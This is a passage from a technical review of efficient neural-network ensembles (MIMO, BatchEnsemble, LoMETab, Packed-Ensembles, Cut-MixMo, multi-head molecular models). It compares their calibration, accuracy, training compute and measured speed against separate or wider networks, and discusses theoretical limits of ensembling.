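More members improved calibration on two datasets, barely changed it on a third and made it much worse on a fourth. The training settings didn't change as the number of members grew, so poor tuning may explain some of the decline. That seems likely on Covertype, where accuracy fell by about 7% with 64 members. The comparison starts from 32 members, so it doesn't show whether TabM is better calibrated than a single MLP.

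LoMETab itself gives the members more freedom to differ. Member k has the weights

$$W_k = W \circ (\mathbf{1} + A_k B_k^\top)$$

where **1** is a matrix of ones and $A_k$ and $B_k$ are narrow matrices with r columns. Unlike BatchEnsemble, LoMETab can change a single weight on its own, even with r = 1, by setting $A_k$ and $B_k$ to zero except at that weight's row and column. With r of 2 or more, it can represent every set of members that BatchEnsemble can, and others besides.

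The size of the random starting values matters as much as r. When the values were small, two members disagreed on about 1% of examples or fewer, whatever the value of r, compared with 5–6% of the Adult examples and 14–17% of the examples in a physics dataset when the values were large. Accuracy was also generally higher with large values.

Calibration again depended on the dataset. On Otto, the most accurate LoMETab network had half as many members as TabM and an ECE of about 0.010, less than a quarter of TabM's. On Covertype, accuracy rose by 2.6% but ECE was at least 15% worse than TabM's. Choi and colleagues selected the best of up to 25 settings for each dataset, so a user should expect smaller improvements. They conclude that more diversity alone doesn't solve calibration.

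### Molecules

*ElemeNet* (Toney, Darouich and colleagues, 2026) describes software that predicts chemical properties from a molecule's structure. The software uses the simplest kind of shared ensemble, a single network body with up to 64 output layers, or heads. This architecture resembles the naive multi-head network, whose outputs become almost identical, but its heads don't each have their own loss.

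For regression, the software treats the mean μ of the heads' predictions and their variance σ² as the parameters of a normal distribution, and trains the whole network to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

Under this loss, identical heads would have a very high loss whenever their prediction was wrong. If the average prediction is off by 1, the loss is 0.5 when the heads' spread σ is 1 and 47.7 when σ is 0.1. To keep the loss low, the spread must therefore roughly match the typical error of the average prediction. This trains the heads' disagreement to estimate the error, whereas in MIMO the disagreement arises because the members learn separately.

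Toney and colleagues call these uncertainties well calibrated, but for regression they measure only the rank correlation between the heads' spread and the actual error. A high correlation means that molecules with a larger spread tend to have larger errors. It doesn't show that the stated uncertainty is the right size, because multiplying every spread by ten would leave the correlation unchanged.

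For the atomisation energy of small organic molecules, the correlation with 64 heads was 0.46 or 0.40, depending on the design of the readout, the layers that turn a molecule's features into a prediction. The alternative was to measure how far a molecule lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. In an ordinary network, this distance had a correlation of at most 0.25. Ensembles also did better in most of the other tests. However, when a transformer readout predicted the HOMO–LUMO gap, an electronic property, for metal complexes, distance in an ordinary network had a correlation of 0.35, higher than any ensemble.

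For classification, the network averages the heads' probabilities and computes one loss on the average. This is joint training at β = 1, which harmed ensembles of strong separate networks. Here it did little harm to accuracy, perhaps because the heads share nearly all their weights, so one head can't leave the others badly undertrained.

The main calibration test was to predict how many atoms of a ligand, a molecule that attaches to a metal, will bind to it. Toney and colleagues held out all ligands that bind through phosphorus as unfamiliar data. They compared a multilayer perceptron readout with a transformer readout:

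| Heads | MLP: ECE, familiar | MLP: ECE, unfamiliar | Transformer: ECE, familiar | Transformer: ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.340 | 0.069 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.403 | 0.032 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.427 | 0.041 | 0.249 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.393 | 0.049 | 0.207 |
| 16 | 0.042 | 0.328 | 0.028 | 0.240 |
| 32 | 0.040 | 0.350 | 0.046 | 0.228 |
| 64 | 0.045 | 0.374 | 0.030 | 0.156 |

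The paper highlights the transformer readout with 64 heads, which reduced ECE by 57% on familiar ligands and 34% on unfamiliar ones. With 32 heads, the reductions were only 33% and 3%. With the MLP readout, 64 heads reduced ECE by about 9% on familiar ligands and raised it by 10% on unfamiliar ones, and five of the six ensembles were worse than the single head on unfamiliar ligands.

Toney and colleagues note that the benefit is sensitive to the number of heads and doesn't grow steadily with it. A real effect of averaging should change little between 32 and 64 heads, so much of the difference between those results is probably variation between training runs. The evidence for better calibration is fairly good for the transformer readout on familiar ligands, where every ensemble beat the single head, but weak elsewhere. The largest calibration gain came from the transformer networks, which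 were also less accurate than the MLP ones in this test (about 76% against 84% on familiar ligands).

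## What do these ensembles cost, and would smaller separate networks do as well?

Havasi and colleagues describe MIMO's extra predictions as "free" and write that the method improves robustness "without increasing compute", referring in both cases to prediction. Training a MIMO network takes several times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and the same resources could instead train several smaller networks or one larger one.

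### Prediction time

The original experiments measured prediction time on one core of a TPUv2, a Google processor for neural networks. On CIFAR, an ordinary Wide ResNet-28-10 took 0.632 milliseconds per image, MIMO 0.639 and four separate networks 2.536. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 took 0.640 milliseconds and MIMO 0.635. That difference must be timing noise, because MIMO does slightly more arithmetic. BatchEnsemble took 2.552 milliseconds on CIFAR, about the same as four separate networks, so its shared weights saved memory but no time on this processor.

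The extra arithmetic can be larger on big images. Laurent and colleagues counted 4.45 billion multiply-adds for a MIMO ResNet-50 with M = 4 on ImageNet, against 4.09 billion for the ordinary network. Nearly all of the difference comes from the first layer, which applies 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels at 112 × 112 positions. Each extra image adds 64 × 3 × 49 × 12,544 = 118 million multiply-adds, so three extra images add about 0.35 billion. A user can avoid this extra arithmetic by summing the encoders' weights after training.

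### Training compute

Batch repetition multiplies the number of passes in each epoch, and MIMO also trained for more epochs than the ordinary network. Counting one pass over the training set as one unit gives:

| | CIFAR | Relative cost | ImageNet | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 200 epochs = 200 | 1 | 90 epochs = 90 | 1 |
| MIMO | 250 epochs × 4 repetitions = 1,000 | 5 | 150 epochs × 2 repetitions = 300 | 3.3 |
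| Four separate networks | 4 × 200 epochs = 800 | 4 | 4 × 90 epochs = 360 | 4 |

On CIFAR, training MIMO therefore took more compute than training the four-network ensemble it was meant to replace. With CIFAR's 50,000 training images, MIMO needed 10 million more training passes than the ensemble. A training pass takes roughly three times as much compute as a prediction pass, because the network also has to compute gradients. MIMO saves three passes per prediction, so it makes up the difference only after about 10 million predictions. A photo service reaches that number quickly, but a research project may never reach it.

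Batch repetition is optional, and without it the relative costs would fall to 1.25 on CIFAR and 1.7 on ImageNet. But it does improve results. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Ramé and colleagues, reducing the repetitions from b = 4 to b = 2 lowered MIMO's accuracy from 83.06% to 82.40% and raised its calibrated NLL from 0.661 to 0.688.

With b = 2, MIMO takes about as long to train as two separate networks, which reached 83.17% and 0.664 in the same experiments. Plain MIMO was worse than this deep ensemble at equal training compute and needed twice the compute to match it. Cut-MixMo at b = 2 did better than the two networks (84.38% and 0.563), but its patch mixing also acts as data augmentation, which the two networks were trained without.

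On Tiny ImageNet, the outcome at equal training compute depended on the width of the base network. Each cell gives accuracy and calibrated NLL:

| Width | Two networks | Cut-MixMo, b = 2 | Four networks | Cut-MixMo, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5%, 1.39 | 63.8%, 1.48 | 67.5%, 1.31 | 64.4%, 1.48 |
| 2 | 68.1%, 1.37 | 68.3%, 1.30 | 69.9%, 1.24 | 69.1%, 1.28 |
| 3 | 68.4%, 1.36 | 69.9%, 1.26 | 69.7%, 1.26 | 70.2%, 1.19 |

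The separate networks were clearly better than Cut-MixMo at normal width, even though they again lacked mixing augmentation, but Cut-MixMo was better on both measures at triple width. Each separate network has the full width, so the ensembles of separate networks take two or four times as long to make a prediction.

### Four thin networks

A fairer comparison for MIMO is an ensemble that takes about as much computation to run as one network. Halving the number of filters in every layer cuts a network's weights and computation to about a quarter, so four such networks together use about as much of both as one full network.

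Havasi and colleagues included this thin ensemble in their CIFAR tables but not in their ImageNet one:

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted NLL | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MIMO | 96.4% | 0.123 | 0.010 | 76.6% | 0.927 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10, thin ensemble | 96.3% | 0.115 | 0.008 | 77.2% | 0.840 | 0.089 |
| CIFAR-100, MIMO | 82.0% | 0.690 | 0.022 | 53.7% | 2.284 | 0.129 |
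| CIFAR-100, thin ensemble | 81.5% | 0.694 | 0.017 | 53.7% | 2.190 | 0.111 |

The thin ensemble has lower ECE than MIMO in all four comparisons and lower NLL in three. MIMO's clearest advantage is half a point of accuracy on CIFAR-100, or 50 of the 10,000 test images, which is little more than one standard error. The differences in ECE are also small on clean images, but not on corrupted ones. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the thin ensemble was better calibrated than four full-width networks, whose ECE was 0.138.

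The thin ensemble needs four passes, so it falls outside the paper's single-pass comparison, but it took only 0.823 milliseconds per image, 29% more than MIMO. The two do about the same amount of arithmetic, so the thin ensemble is probably slower because the processor handles small layers less efficiently.

The thin ensemble has a much larger advantage in training. If its four members trained for 200 epochs like the other ensembles, together they needed about as much arithmetic as one ordinary network, a fifth of what MIMO needed. Even if its training, like its prediction, was 30% slower than expected from the amount of arithmetic, MIMO would have to classify nearly 400 million images before its faster predictions made up for its longer training.

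On these figures, the thin ensemble is the better choice for anyone who expects fewer predictions than that, or who cares most about confidence on degraded images. It is also more flexible, because its members can run on separate processors and a busy system can skip one or two of them, whereas MIMO always computes all its predictions together. MIMO is preferable when one full network only just meets a strict latency limit, or when the number of predictions is very large.

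These comparisons are limited, as usual, because neither method used temperature scaling. The lack of an ImageNet result also matters, because a ResNet-50 has little spare capacity on ImageNet and four half-width networks might each be too weak.

### Splitting a fixed number of parameters

Other experiments suggest that the thin ensemble's good results are not due to chance. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compares one network with 2, 4, 8 or more narrower ones that together have the same number of parameters. It tests two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a transformer on translation between German and English.

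Splitting helped for every combination of architecture and dataset, except at the smallest budgets. On CIFAR-100, a single Wide ResNet-28-10 reached 80.60% accuracy, while an ensemble of sixteen networks, each a quarter as wide and with about a sixteenth of the parameters, reached 82.52%. Calibrated NLL improved wherever accuracy did, so a general reduction in confidence doesn't explain the gain. The best number of networks was the same for both measures or slightly larger for NLL.

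Chirkova and colleagues explain the exception for small budgets by comparing the gain from widening a network with the gain from averaging several. A very small network improves quickly as it gets wider, so dividing it loses more than averaging gains. A large network hardly improves with further width, while averaging still helps, so dividing it loses little. As the budget grows, the best split therefore has more and larger networks. The best split also depends on tuning. Better regularisation mostly helped the wide convolutional networks, which moved the best split towards fewer, larger members.

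This is a serious challenge to MIMO, which also works best when the base network has capacity to spare. Those are the networks that benefit from being split into separate parts, and the separate parts use all their weights. In experiments by Ramé and colleagues, two ordinary networks of width 7 had 35.9 million parameters together, against 36.6 million for MIMO at width 10. On CIFAR-100 the pair reached 82.94% accuracy and a calibrated NLL of 0.673. MIMO was worse with b = 2 (82.40% and 0.688) and marginally better with b = 4 (83.06% and 0.661). Training the pair takes about as much compute as training a single network of width 10, so MIMO with b = 4 used roughly four times as much compute as the pair.

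Cut-MixMo has a stronger case. Here both sides trained with CutMix, and Cut-MixMo used b = 4:

| Parameters (millions) | Two separate networks | Accuracy, NLL | Cut-MixMo | Accuracy, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Width 3 | 83.1%, 0.644 | Width 4 | 81.7%, 0.635 |
| About 18 | Width 5 | 84.6%, 0.596 | Width 7 | 84.9%, 0.543 |
| About 36 | Width 7 | 85.5%, 0.573 | Width 10 | 85.8%, 0.524 |
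| About 72 | Width 10 | 85.7%, 0.571 | Width 14 | 86.2%, 0.518 |

From 18 million parameters upwards, Cut-MixMo is slightly more accurate than the pair of separate networks, and its NLL is about 0.05 lower. At 6 million, it is 1.4 points less accurate and has a slightly lower NLL, although the pair has 12% more parameters at that size. Cut-MixMo again used about four times as much training compute. Training a pair of CutMix networks with the same repetition would show how much of Cut-MixMo's lead at larger widths comes from the method.

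Mixing also changes whether one wide network or several narrow ones work better. Five ordinary networks of width 3 had a calibrated NLL about 0.10 lower than one network of width 7, which has a similar number of parameters. With Cut-MixMo, the single wide network had the lower NLL, by about 0.04. Ramé and colleagues conclude that their method makes the choice between one network and several less important.

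### Measured speed of grouped convolutions

Packed-Ensembles run separate narrow networks side by side in a single pass, which should avoid the inefficiency of running them in turn. With α = 2 and γ = 2, a packed ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 needs 1.00 billion multiply-adds per image against 1.30 billion for the ordinary network, so it ought to be faster. Laurent and colleagues measured the speeds on an RTX 3090 graphics card with M = 4:

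| | Images per second, 32-bit | Images per second, 16-bit | Seconds per training epoch, 32-bit | Seconds per training epoch, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 3,709 | 5,718 | 37 | 22 |
| MIMO | 3,574 | 5,649 | 38 | 24 |
| BatchEnsemble | 1,809 | 1,916 | 59 | 54 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 1,501 | 3,440 | 175 | 52 |
| Deep ensemble | 1,001 | 1,609 | 145 | 85 |

With 32-bit numbers, Packed-Ensembles predicted 2.5 times more slowly than the single network despite doing less arithmetic, and its training epochs took longer than those of the full deep ensemble. With 16-bit numbers, it was clearly faster than the deep ensemble, but still 1.7 times slower than the single network at prediction and 2.3 times slower in training. The paper's main text calls the increase over a single network insignificant, which these measurements don't support.

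Laurent and colleagues attribute the slowness to memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can fetch numbers from memory. An ordinary 3-by-3 convolution with 64 output channels uses each number it fetches in 64 × 9 = 576 multiplications. In the packed version, α = 2 doubles the 64 channels to 128, and each of the four subnetworks gets 32. (Laurent and colleagues don't divide groups this small any further.) Each number is then used for only 32 channels, or 288 multiplications. The processor does the same amount of arithmetic but has to fetch about twice as many numbers, so it can be waiting for data much of the time. Using 16-bit numbers helps this design so much because it halves the amount of data. Better software for grouped convolutions could narrow the gap further.

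On ImageNet, the packed ResNet-50 used α = 3, which gave it 59.1 million parameters and 9.29 billion multiply-adds, more than twice as many of each as the ordinary network, but it was only 0.1 points more accurate. The packed version four times as wide had about as many parameters as the single network of that width (392 million against 384 million) and was 1.1 points more accurate.

MIMO is nearly as fast as the single network in every column of the table, but its training times evidently exclude batch repetition. With the original CIFAR schedule of 250 epochs and four repetitions, MIMO would take about 6.8 hours to train in 16-bit precision on this card. The deep ensemble would take 4.7 hours to train for 200 epochs, Packed-Ensembles 2.9 and the single network 1.2.

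### Would one larger network do as well?

In the image experiments, a single larger network mostly failed to match an ensemble, so extra parameters alone don't seem to explain the ensemble's benefit. On CIFAR-100, one CutMix network of width 14 reached 84.3% accuracy and a calibrated NLL of 0.645, while an ensemble of two networks of width 7, with half as many parameters in total, reached 85.5% and 0.573.

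On ImageNet, the double-width ResNet-50 of Havasi and colleagues took 1.674 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.640 for the ordinary one. It was more accurate (77.9% against 76.1%), but its NLL was hardly better (0.938 against 0.943). Four networks of normal width took 2.624 milliseconds and had an NLL of 0.877, and MIMO reached 0.887 in 0.635 milliseconds. Temperature scaling would probably help the wide network most, since its ECE of 0.072 was the worst of the four. Even so, if probabilities matter more than accuracy, MIMO improves the network here with much less computation than extra width.

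There is a theoretical argument on the other side. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study random-feature regression, a simplified neural network in which only the last layer learns. The model computes D fixed random features of the input and predicts a weighted sum of them:

$$h(x) = \frac{\theta_1 f_1(x) + \theta_2 f_2(x) + \dots + \theta_D f_D(x)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

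Training changes only the weights $\theta_i$, not the features $f_i$. If there are more features than training examples, the model can fit every example exactly, and training finds the exact fit with the smallest weights. Dern and colleagues proved that the average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

An ensemble of finite models should be about as accurate as a single model with the same total number of features. Models of every width share the same average prediction, so their expected errors can differ only through their variance, which is roughly c/D for a model with D features and some constant c. Averaging M of these models reduces the variance to c/(MD), the same as for one model with MD features. With a small penalty on large weights, the difference between the two infinite models grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

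Dern and colleagues confirmed this for random-feature models, and also for small ordinary neural networks that predict California house prices from 12,000 training examples. Earlier experiments on images had suggested the same, since the predictions of an ensemble of four ResNet-18s correlated strongly with those of one network four times as wide. But the wider network has about sixteen times as many parameters as one ResNet-18, while the ensemble has only four times as many, so the single network needed about four times the ensemble's parameters to imitate it.

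Splitting the budget may have helped Chirkova and colleagues because of the type of task. The theory and its tests concern regression, whereas the cases in which ensembles did better involve choosing among classes or words. Learned features could also matter, since the theorem assumes fixed ones, but the small networks in the house-price test learned their features too. Regularisation doesn't explain the benefit, because Chirkova and colleagues found the same effect with no weight penalty or dropout.

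Language models provide another counterexample. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies the loss one could reach from a given amount of data with unlimited computation. The limit was lower for an ensemble with ever more models of a fixed size, differing only in their random start and data order, than for a single ever larger model. These ensembles average logits instead of probabilities, so the choice of what to average can't be the whole explanation either. Dern and colleagues acknowledge that random features don't fully explain neural networks, and present their results as compatible with ensembles being useful.

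Their second result concerns uncertainty rather than accuracy. In their model, the variance among members equals the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model. Disagreement therefore measures how much a prediction would change with more capacity, which is not necessarily high where data are scarce. Disagreement is proportional to data scarcity if the features follow a normal distribution, but the two differed substantially with ReLU-type features, which most networks use. This is a reason to test disagreement as a warning signal on the data at hand before relying on it.

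### Less disagreement in wide networks

If a wide network behaves like an average of many small ones, the members of an ensemble of wide networks will differ little in their predictions. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts from a case where this must happen. If four members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 to a class, the average of the first two is 0.7, and so is the average of the last two. Comparing only these averages shows no disagreement, although the members differ widely. In general, the averages of large groups all approach the same value.

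Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of increasing size, starting with 24 groups of one and ending with two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the measured disagreement between them shrank and became slightly worse at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, widening the networks also reduced disagreement, on both digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same.

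Although the wider ensembles showed less disagreement, they became slightly better at detecting the clothing pictures as unfamiliar in the digit experiment. A disagreement threshold chosen for a small ensemble would fail on a wide one, but the order of the images when ranked by disagreement can stay the same.

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement from a single network by learning ten masks, each selecting a different part of its weights. The resulting ensemble disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks, but it was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network was when using its own uncertainty. Similar extractions from pretrained image networks gave mixed results, and for the ResNets, calibration was always worse until temperature scaling was applied. Kirsch considers these results consistent with the idea that wide networks act as implicit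 ensembles, but not proof of it.

In the MixMo experiments, the gain from adding a second network seems to shrink only modestly as the networks get wider. On CIFAR-100, a second ordinary network lowered calibrated NLL by 0.091 at width 7 and by 0.074 at width 14. Ramé and colleagues argue that Cut-MixMo makes large networks easier to ensemble, but their figures show a similar decline for Cut-MixMo, from 0.046 at width 7 to 0.039 at width 14. Pairs of wide Cut-MixMo networks do well because each network is better to begin with, even though the second one adds less than it does for ordinary networks.
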